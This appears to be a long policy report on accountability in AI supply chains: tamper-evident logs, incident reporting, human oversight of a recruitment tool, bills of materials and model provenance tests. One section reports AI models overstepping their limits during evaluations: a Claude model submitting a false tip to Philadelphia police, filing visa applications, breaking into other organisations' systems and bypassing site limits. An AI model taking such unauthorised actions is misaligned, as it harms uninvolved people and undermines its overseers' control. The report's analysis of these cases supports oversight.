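| 3. Seconds the reviewer spent | 12 | 134 | 12 | 444 |

If the forger changes only the score, the check fails at the first entry, because 548 doesn't match the stored 558. If the forger replaces that hash too, the check fails at the second entry, so a consistent forgery needs a new hash for every later entry. A forger could easily get around the toy function, since a score of 1,058 would also give 558. SHA-256 is designed to make finding such a substitute practically impossible.

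But a firm that controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes, and the forged log will pass the check. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a copy of the last hash. If the employer had sent 134 to an outside timestamping service that evening, a rewritten log ending in 444 would not match it. Ojewale and colleagues offer this kind of outside anchoring as an option for stronger systems, as well as digital signatures. Signatures help when several firms write to one log, but a firm that has its own signing key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original.

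Cutting off the end of a log is easier still. If the employer deletes the third entry, the first two still pass. A plain chain reveals the deletion only if someone outside knows the last hash or the number of entries, though Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain reveals truncation. The employer has the most reason to delete the last entry because it records the 12 seconds.

With an outside anchor, the method proves that nobody has changed the log since the anchoring, but not that the entries were complete, or true when the software wrote them. If a recruiter rejects someone after a phone call, the log has no entry for it, and the chain still passes the check. Investigators can find some omissions by comparing logs from firms with different interests. If the developer billed the vendor for 1,204 calls on a day when the vendor logged 1,150, the vendor's log is missing 54. This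 is another reason to want the supplier's log even when the vendor's looks complete.

The method takes little work to add to existing software, judging by the published code. It is not known whether it improves anyone's conduct. Ojewale and colleagues haven't tested it with auditors or regulators, and they call for field experiments on whether firms behave differently when such a log exists.

### Keeping logs and protecting privacy

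The log that could help the applicant prove discrimination also contains her CV, and perhaps details of the illness or child that explains her employment gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Someone could steal a large archive of rejected applications, or a vendor could be tempted to train a model on it. Employers could also use log entries such as the 12 seconds to measure how fast reviewers work. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, and recommend recording who looks at the logs.

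The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short, depending on the country. In Germany, a rejected applicant generally has two months to bring a discrimination claim to the employer and another three to sue, so logs kept for six months would usually still exist when the case began. In France, the applicant has five years to sue from the time the discrimination comes to light, so an employer could meet the Act's minimum and still have no logs to show a court. The GDPR doesn't force employers to delete the logs that early, because its right to erasure has an exception for data that someone needs to establish or defend a legal claim.

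Storing hashes instead of text reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. The software by Ojewale and colleagues can record only the hash of each request and response. If the applicant still has her CV, and the tool sent it unchanged, anyone can check that its hash matches the one in the log. But nobody can recover a deleted text from its hash, so an investigator couldn't rerun the test if the applicant had lost her copy. Hashes of short entries aren't private. Someone who wants to know a whole-number score between 0 and 100 can hash all 101 possibilities and compare each hash with the one in the log. Adding a secret random number before hashing prevents this.

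A firm could reasonably keep the full text separately from the chain until the deadline for claims has passed, and stop deletion as soon as someone complains. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain, and keep the times, versions and hashes for longer.

### Who has to report an incident

Firms don't share their logs unless someone asks for them. Reporting duties are supposed to make firms disclose the worst cases without being asked. The table compares the EU's two reporting duties with the one in California's SB 53.

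| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (providers of high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | Immediately once a link to the system is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of awareness; 10 days for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | National market surveillance authority | None required |
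| AI Act, Article 55 (developers of models with systemic risk) | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
| SB 53 (developers above the computing threshold) | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of the model or loss of control over it; certain deception of the developer by the model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 |

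New York's RAISE Act will shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours for developers it covers.

Only Article 73 is likely to matter to a job applicant, because discrimination by a recruitment tool can breach duties that protect fundamental rights. An employer that identifies such an incident must tell the vendor immediately, and then the authorities. A single score two points below a cut-off doesn't look like an incident. A pattern of discrimination appears only when someone compares hundreds of logged scores, and the reporting period doesn't start until someone is aware of it. After an incident, the vendor must inform the authorities before changing the tool in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The article places no such restriction on the developer, whose model might change in the meantime.

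None of the three rules requires a firm to tell the people affected. They may hear from the authority, or from the press.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which sorts actions its Claude models took on real websites into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a fee or access token to reach data, and using link shorteners to avoid a limit.

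In the case that attracted the most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. It left the name and contact fields blank, which the form allowed. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

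ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates from a police statement. Claude sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". It was actually 81 days, as Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident and another 9 to report it.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. It had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. Because the contact fields were blank, the police had little reason to suspect that an AI company had sent it. The spam marking prevented any harm, since Anthropic's warning came too late to do so. If the tip had reached detectives, they could have spent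 almost 12 weeks on a false lead before the warning arrived.

The reporting rules would hardly have helped. Nobody was killed or injured and the incident happened in Pennsylvania, so it doesn't seem to meet the triggers in SB 53 or the AI Act. Even if one of those laws had applied, Anthropic took only nine days and would have met a 15-day deadline that runs from discovery.

The US State Department waited longer. An official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that the department learned on 8 October that an Anthropic model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May. The department hadn't processed any of them. The White House's AI task force responded by demanding that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately, and told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards "the entities involved and the public".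 These demands come closer to what affected people need than the European or Californian rules do, but the task force named no penalties and didn't specify whether "immediately" runs from the incident or from its discovery.

Anthropic had kept records of what its models did, but it had to search them. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, shows how hard that can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed some transcripts, which turned up in August when staff were preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2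 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases as serious as the first four. But a search for break-ins can easily miss a misused web form, and Anthropic didn't discover the false tip until almost three weeks after publishing that result.

The four break-ins also had a supply-chain cause. All happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A log of the instructions alone would have misled investigators, so they also needed the record of network connections.

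Anthropic's October report seems to go beyond what any of these rules required. Anthropic withholds the names of most organisations involved, to protect their systems and because they asked, which makes it hard for outsiders to check its assessment that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The authorities' own statements support that assessment for the police tip and the visa forms. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). It has also built a tool to detect and block such behaviour, which stopped every case in the report when Anthropic tested it, according to a passage quoted by Slashdot. This is weak evidence that the tool would stop new kinds of misbehaviour, because Anthropic already knew about the cases it tested. A legal duty to search logs at fixed intervals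 would do more to reduce the 72 days than a shorter reporting deadline, which could only have reduced the nine days.

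## What human reviewers can do with the information they get

The reviewer in the log above rejected the applicant without opening the full application, although it was available. Better records from the vendor or the developer wouldn't have changed that decision. The AI Act relies on reviewers to catch what other safeguards miss, but most of the research on whether better information helps them do so is discouraging.

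### What the law expects of a reviewer

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the vendor to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table shows what information they need to do each one. Several entries draw on the questions that Punzi and colleagues derived from Article 14.

| Ability | Information it presupposes | Likely obstacle |
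|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions | How well this version handles applications like these, what scores normally look like, when the model changes | The developer's minimum documentation contains no test results, and the model can change under the same name |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output | How often the tool is wrong, and how often reviewers accept its wrong answers | Nobody knows the second figure unless the employer tests its reviewers |
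| Interpret the output correctly | How much a score varies, and whether the summary reflects what produced it | The vendor can't look inside a closed model |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The application itself, the job criteria, the situations in which the tool is unreliable | Reading takes time |
| Stop the system | What a malfunction looks like, and what happens to applications already processed | The reviewer sees one case at a time |

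Some of this information would be easy to provide and immediately useful. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that repeated scores for the same application have a standard deviation of 5 points. An applicant whose average score is 60 would then get 58 or less about a third of the time. A reviewer who knew this wouldn't treat 58 as a clear fail against a cut-off of 60.

The summary is harder to interpret. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that a language model asked to explain its reasoning will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true. If the tool's summary attributes a low score to a career gap, the reviewer can check whether the gap exists, but not whether it lowered the score.

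The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also follow the vendor's instructions for use, monitor the tool, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

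Neither article sets a minimum time per application or a test that reviewers must pass. An employer could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to override the tool, then assign her 600 applications a day, which leaves 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. A regulator might decide that she lacked the "necessary support", but the Act gives no figure to compare her workload with.

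### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that requiring human oversight can do harm by making bad systems look acceptable. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement. The policies mostly concern governments, but Green notes that much of the analysis also applies elsewhere.

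The argument begins with the premise that these policies treat an algorithm as acceptable if a person has some control over the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR fits this description. It restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a firm has an incentive to add a person who approves whatever the machine proposes. The AI Act fits it less well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data governance. In principle, then, a vendor can't excuse an inaccurate tool by saying that a person reviews its output.

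Green's central premise is that people can't reliably oversee algorithms. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which inflated detention rates, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green also objects that organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction.

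Defenders of oversight can reply that it fails under particular conditions, which employers could change. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) proposes four requirements: the overseer must have the power to change the outcome, know when and how to intervene, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that motivation has to last, so it depends partly on how employers design the job. A tired reviewer with a quota fails to meet several of these requirements, whatever information she has. Green accepts that it is an open question how far oversight can improve, and cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Employers can learn from this reply what to fix, but it doesn't show that most of them are able to fix it.

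Green also argues that requiring oversight creates a false sense of security if the oversight doesn't work. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a score predicting reoffending at sentencing, provided that they used their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any.

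*Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, defends oversight on different grounds, connecting it with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias. The applicant with the career gap might reasonably want a person to consider why she took three years off, even if that person predicts job performance no better than the tool. This seems right, but it justifies oversight only if somebody actually considers her reasons.

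Green's last premise is that oversight moves blame from those who chose the system to those who operate it. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the system was, by the chief's account, wrong 96% of the time. In a long supply chain, even more firms can blame the reviewer. Article 26 partly counters this, because an employer that gave its reviewer no authority or support has breached its own duty.

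Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show experimentally that people can oversee it, before they adopt it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use. Democratic approval makes little sense for a private employer's recruitment tool, but the employer could easily be required to provide the same kind of evidence. This requirement would also address the main weakness of Article 14, which sets out what reviewers must be able to do but doesn't require anyone to test whether they can.

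### What reviewers did when they knew more

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how reviewers choose when they have little information about the AI advising them. In the experiment, 528 people in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. For each job, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants first chose without AI. They then received AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, but nobody told them about the bias.

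For high-status jobs, participants chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time without AI. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. Participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the AI's when its bias was moderate, and they resisted slightly when it was severe. Even participants who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference.

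Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single shortlist was clearly wrong. The bias was visible only across many shortlists, so even a conscientious reviewer who sees one at a time can hardly catch it. To detect it, someone at the employer has to look at the totals.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing whether a warning helps. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan, and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in a real task. One group decided alone, another used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the third used a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

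The researchers told this last group that the AI took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so participants could see that men gained points for their gender. They followed this AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those using the generic AI discriminated against them. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians.

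The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their overrides didn't remove the bias. This doesn't show that warnings are useless, because every group that used the biased AI received one, and the bias might have been worse without it. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

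Explanations can make human review worse. In a study by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), which Green cites, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve accuracy more than showing the AI's confidence did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people estimating apartment prices were worse at catching a model's large errors when they could see how it worked. Other research has found that people trust a recommendation more even when its explanation has nothing to do with how the algorithm works, which is worrying for a recruitment tool that writes fluent summaries. But the evidence is mixed, and Wilson and colleagues also cite studies in which explanations reduced overreliance or were more valuable on difficult tasks.

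The case for telling reviewers the error rate is stronger. Green cites research in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Knowing the true rate would at least have given officers a reason to doubt a match, though it might not have helped them identify the incorrect ones.

Changing the order in which people see information is more promising. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. In the municipal case described earlier, recruiters and managers used to score candidates independently, and one way of introducing the tool would have removed that step. An employer could keep it by hiding the tool's score until the reviewer has recorded her own. Doing this for every candidate would take time that the employer bought the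 tool to save, so the employer might do it only for a random sample and for scores near the cut-off.

### Measuring whether oversight took place

The override rate, the share of a tool's outputs that reviewers change, means little unless one also knows how often the tool is wrong. Yet regulators and employers often look at it first. According to Green, some official guidance suggests that decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with an algorithm too often.

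Suppose two employers each process 10,000 applications, and the reviewer at each overrides 1% of the tool's recommendations. The first employer's tool is wrong 1% of the time, and the reviewer catches 90% of its errors and mistakenly overrides 10 correct recommendations. The second employer's tool is wrong 10% of the time, and the reviewer overrides 100 recommendations at random to appear diligent.

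| | Excellent tool, attentive reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 90 | 10 |
| Overrides that created an error | 10 | 90 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 20 | 1,080 |
| Expected catches if the employer plants 10 errors | 9 | 0.1 |

The test in the last row takes the least effort to tell the two reviewers apart, and the employer doesn't need to know how accurate the tool is. The employer adds fictitious applications with deliberate errors to the reviewer's queue, such as a summary that omits a required licence. With ten planted errors, the attentive reviewer would catch at least seven about 99% of the time, while the inattentive one would miss all ten about 90% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known-wrong cases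 in training, and these could also be used for such tests.

Planted errors have to be unmistakable, which limits what they can test. A reviewer may spot every missing licence and still accept a biased ranking. The applications containing the errors also have to look ordinary, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests.

The two reviewers also differ in how often their overrides are correct (90% against 10%), but measuring this requires someone to determine the right answer, which is difficult in hiring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a vendor may measure fairness with a statistical formula, while EU discrimination law depends more on context and judges' intuition. An override could therefore be an error by the vendor's standard but correct by a court's. Employers also rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed. A second person could assess a sample of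 cases without seeing the tool's score or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include accepted recommendations, because checking only overrides would miss 990 of the second employer's errors. Comparing overrides across groups of applicants, as Green suggests for race, could reveal bias that the reviewers introduce.

Time spent per case is better evidence that oversight was missing than that it took place. Nobody can read a full application in 12 seconds. But Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute per qualified résumé, to match real screening, and the participants still followed the AI.

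The reviewer's authority should also leave evidence. If an override requires a written justification and a manager's approval while an acceptance takes one click, the employer is discouraging overrides, although the extra step may also prevent bad ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career when she works under a throughput target. An investigator could check how often managers reversed overrides and whether reviewers who made many of them had worse appraisals. These checks should be repeated because reviewers' habits can change. The same work cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, in which judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

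### How courts have judged claims of human involvement

Uber told the courts in Amsterdam that its staff, not its software, had decided to close the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the decisions fell under Article 22 of the GDPR because Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Among other gaps, Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers in person. Besides having a review team, Uber needed evidence of what the team could do and had done in these cases.

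SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

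The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could apply to recruitment. If an employer rejects nearly everyone who scores below 60, the vendor may be making automated decisions of its own, even if its contract leaves the final decision to the employer. That would give applicants rights against the vendor, which a later section covers.

Both employers in the example above would have a problem, because their reviewers agreed with the tool 99% of the time. The employer with the attentive reviewer could produce records showing that she had read the applications, judged a sample before seeing the score, and caught nine of ten planted errors. A court might still find that this employer draws strongly on the score, since SCHUFA didn't settle how much independent agreement counts. The employer whose reviewer spent 12 seconds on a summary could show little more than that a person clicked the button.

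## Checking whether disclosures are true

A vendor can give an employer a detailed but false account of what its recruitment tool is made of. The employer usually cannot tell, because it never receives the parts. The vendor may be equally unable to check what the developer tells it.

### Bills of materials and signatures

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an AI system's components. The idea began in manufacturing and spread to software, where firms use such lists to check quickly whether a product contains a component with a known flaw. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes two widely used software formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP. Neither originally had a proper place for datasets or models, but both now have AI extensions. Pepe and D'Amici (2026) note in *AIGen* that there are still few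 tools for filling in SPDX's AI and dataset sections automatically.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) proposes a fuller list than most. Applied to the recruitment tool, it would cover:

- the language model, with a hash of the model file
- the data
- the software libraries that the tool depends on
- the hardware
- the people and organisations involved
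- how and where the tool runs.

The hash, a short code of the kind that protects logs, ties the entry to one exact file. The accuracy of the rest of the list depends on whoever filled it in. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used an OWASP program that builds a CycloneDX list from the information on a model's public page. It then checked whether each list was readable and had the expected fields, so a list with a false licence would pass. Lists also go out of date, and *AIBoMGen* (2026) gives the manual work of maintaining them as one reason few firms use them.

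Signing lets people check part of the list. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a stable version of its model-signing software, developed with Google, Nvidia and the security firm HiddenLayer. The software hashes each of a model's files, puts the hashes in one document, and signs it with a key linked to the signer's identity. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the hashing and check the signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the files came from whoever controls that identity, and nobody has altered them since they were signed.

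A signature doesn't show that a model is good. A developer can sign a model that marks people down for career gaps, and the signature will be valid. A start-up can also download someone else's model, rename it and sign it as its own. In the running example, the model stays with the cloud host, so the vendor has no files to check.

### Missing and wrong labels on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, hosts more than two million of them, and uploaders fill in most of the labels themselves. In June 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined 317,133 language models on the site in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*. More than half of the entries for the licence and for the method of reuse (how someone derived the model from an earlier one) were empty.

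The researchers tried to recover the missing labels from configuration files, which the site's most popular software needs to load a model. The names of the settings in these files change predictably. A derived model often loses general text-generation settings and gains settings for a particular task or for compression. Classifiers trained on these names and the site's tags predicted a model's type correctly 97.7% of the time and its task 91.3% of the time.

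Ajibode and colleagues then filled in labels for 167,089 models. The number of derivation chains they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788, and the number of licence chains from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns containing a conflict rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. The most common conflict was a non-commercial model with a descendant licensed for commercial use.

These results help to show which models need a closer look, but a vendor can't use a classifier's prediction as a defence if the owner never granted a licence. The method also needs a public configuration file, which a closed commercial product doesn't have.

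Older studies found similar gaps, as well as labels that were plainly wrong. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets and found that, on popular hosting sites, over 70% of licences were missing and error rates exceeded 50%. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model descriptions on Hugging Face and found that uploaders were least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Employers most need the last two. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced which models were derived from which among 1.86 million models and found that licences tended to shift from restrictive to permissive, often in breach of the parent model's terms.

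### How Cursor's base model came to light

In March 2026, the US company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model for its coding tool Cursor. The announcement didn't mention that Anysphere had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that displays outgoing requests. The requests included a model identifier whose last part began with "kimi-k2p5-rl".

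An Anysphere executive confirmed the connection within hours. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that by 21 March co-founder Aman Sanger had called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. Rush then named Kimi K2.5 as the base model in Anysphere's *A technical report on Composer 2*, and Cursor later named it as the base of Composer 2.5 too.

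Anysphere had Moonshot's permission to use the model. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used it through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. It is less clear whether Anysphere had to credit Moonshot publicly. A user in the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* quoted a clause in Kimi's licence that requires products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met this requirement, but the partnership could have had its own terms.

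Fynn could make the discovery only because Anysphere had neglected to block this kind of interception for Composer 2. It had been blocked for Cursor's previous model, and Anysphere soon blocked it for Composer 2. Even with the interception, Fynn would have found nothing useful if Anysphere had renamed the model. An employer is in a worse position than Fynn, because the recruitment tool's requests to the language model are sent from the vendor's servers.

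The case also appears in a November report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026). They warn that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin, and that tracing the results is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

Their other two examples are Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, and one handles about 80,000 guest and host conversations a day (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). DoorDash reported 25 Chinese model families in real use, meaning each had cost at least $5,000 to run. It could replace most of them almost at once, but one might take six months. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that both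 companies said they had paid no Chinese developer. An investigator who looked only at invoices could therefore have missed their use of these models. The committees got these figures by requesting documents and briefings.

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the chairmen wrote the report to argue for American alternatives. Their point about tracing applies to models from any country, though. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for where models come from. A company that leaves its base model out of an announcement could also leave it out of a bill of materials, unless somebody can test the entry.

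### Inferring a base model from weights or outputs

The easiest test compares weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have largely unrelated weights even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. A close match between corresponding weights is therefore strong evidence of shared origin. But outsiders rarely get the weights of a commercial model (the next section covers auditors' access), so most recent tests use only the model's outputs.

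Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, test whether a suspect model *g* agrees with a possible parent *f* more often than it agrees with unrelated models:

1. Choose *m* control models that resemble *f* in purpose but are clearly not ancestors of *g*.
2. Draw *T* short random prompts whose next word is hard to predict. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost any model continues it with "be".
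3. Send the prompts to every model and keep only the first token (a word or part of one) of each answer.
4. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which *f* and *g* gave the same token, and μᵢ, the same share for *g* and each control model.
5. For each control, use a z-test to test the null hypothesis that μ ≤ μᵢ against the alternative that μ > μᵢ.
6. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compare the *k*-th with 0.05/(*m* − *k* + 1). This is the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which allows for the number of tests. Conclude that *g* derives from *f* only if every *p*-value is at or below its threshold.

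The z-statistic is *z* = (μ − μᵢ)/√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*T*), where *p̄* is the average of the two shares. Suppose that over 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the possible parent 52% of the time and with the closest control 41% of the time. Then *z* is about 4.9, which is very strong evidence that the suspect agrees more often with the possible parent. If the closest control agreed 50% of the time, *z* would be 0.9 and the *p*-value about 0.19, so the result would be inconclusive. The same two-point gap over 10,000 prompts would give a *p*-value of about 0.002.

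Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters. When it identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90–95% of the time, and it found 80–90% of the derived models. The 5% threshold limits only errors due to chance. A firm could still be wrongly accused if its model resembles another because both were trained on similar data, or if the controls were badly chosen.

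How well the method works also depends heavily on the format of the prompts. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) retested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and measured its AUC, the probability that a related pair of models scores higher than an unrelated pair, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.988 when both models received plain text, but 0.556 on the paper's main benchmark, where many pairs received prompts in different formats. The paper was promoting a rival method, but an investigator would expect to meet mismatched formats in practice.

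Their own method, Stemma, uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a suspect model is related to a source model. It selects 40 questions that the source model consistently and confidently gets wrong, with an answer that an unrelated model rarely gives, then counts how often the suspect makes the same mistakes. A teacher might similarly suspect copying when two exam papers contain the same odd errors. Checking a suspect took 38 seconds. In a test on 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs with its threshold set to flag 1% of the unrelated ones.

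Those rates make a positive result about 88 times as likely for a related model as for an unrelated one. An investigator who was 50% confident that a vendor had used a particular model would be 99% confident after a positive result. But if the investigator were screening a market where only one vendor in a hundred used it, a positive result would raise confidence to 47%. Zhang and colleagues say that nobody should attribute a model on the score alone.

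It is unclear whether either test would have caught Composer 2. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters, far more than any model in these experiments, and Anysphere said about three quarters of the computing for Composer 2 went into its own further training. Heavy retraining can erase the similarities the tests rely on. Neither team tested its method against a firm trying to evade detection, for example by retraining its model on the test questions.

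Both tests also require the tester to be able to ask the model multiple-choice questions. A vendor usually can, but an employer that can only upload CVs and receive scores can't. Stemma also needs the source model's internal probabilities for each answer, which are available for open models but often not for closed ones.

A developer that kept the order of its training data can also use it to test whether a suspect model was derived from its own. Language models tend to retain text from late in training slightly better. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) therefore tests whether the suspect model's behaviour, or even just its published text, correlates with that order. If the developer shuffled the data randomly, an independent model would show this correlation only by chance. The test avoids the problem of choosing controls, but only someone with the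 developer's records can run it.

### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation could tell the vendor whether the model it uses today is the one it tested in January. The host would run the model on a chip that reports what it has loaded:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes the software that it loads, which can in turn hash the model file.
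3. The vendor sends a random number, so that the host can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs the hashes together with that number.
5. The vendor checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it recorded in January.

Confidential computing slows a model only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They worked with Phala, a company that sells confidential computing.

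The vendor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server processors and forge their reports. A developer that runs its model in its own data centre could carry out the same attack, though an independent cloud host has less reason to.

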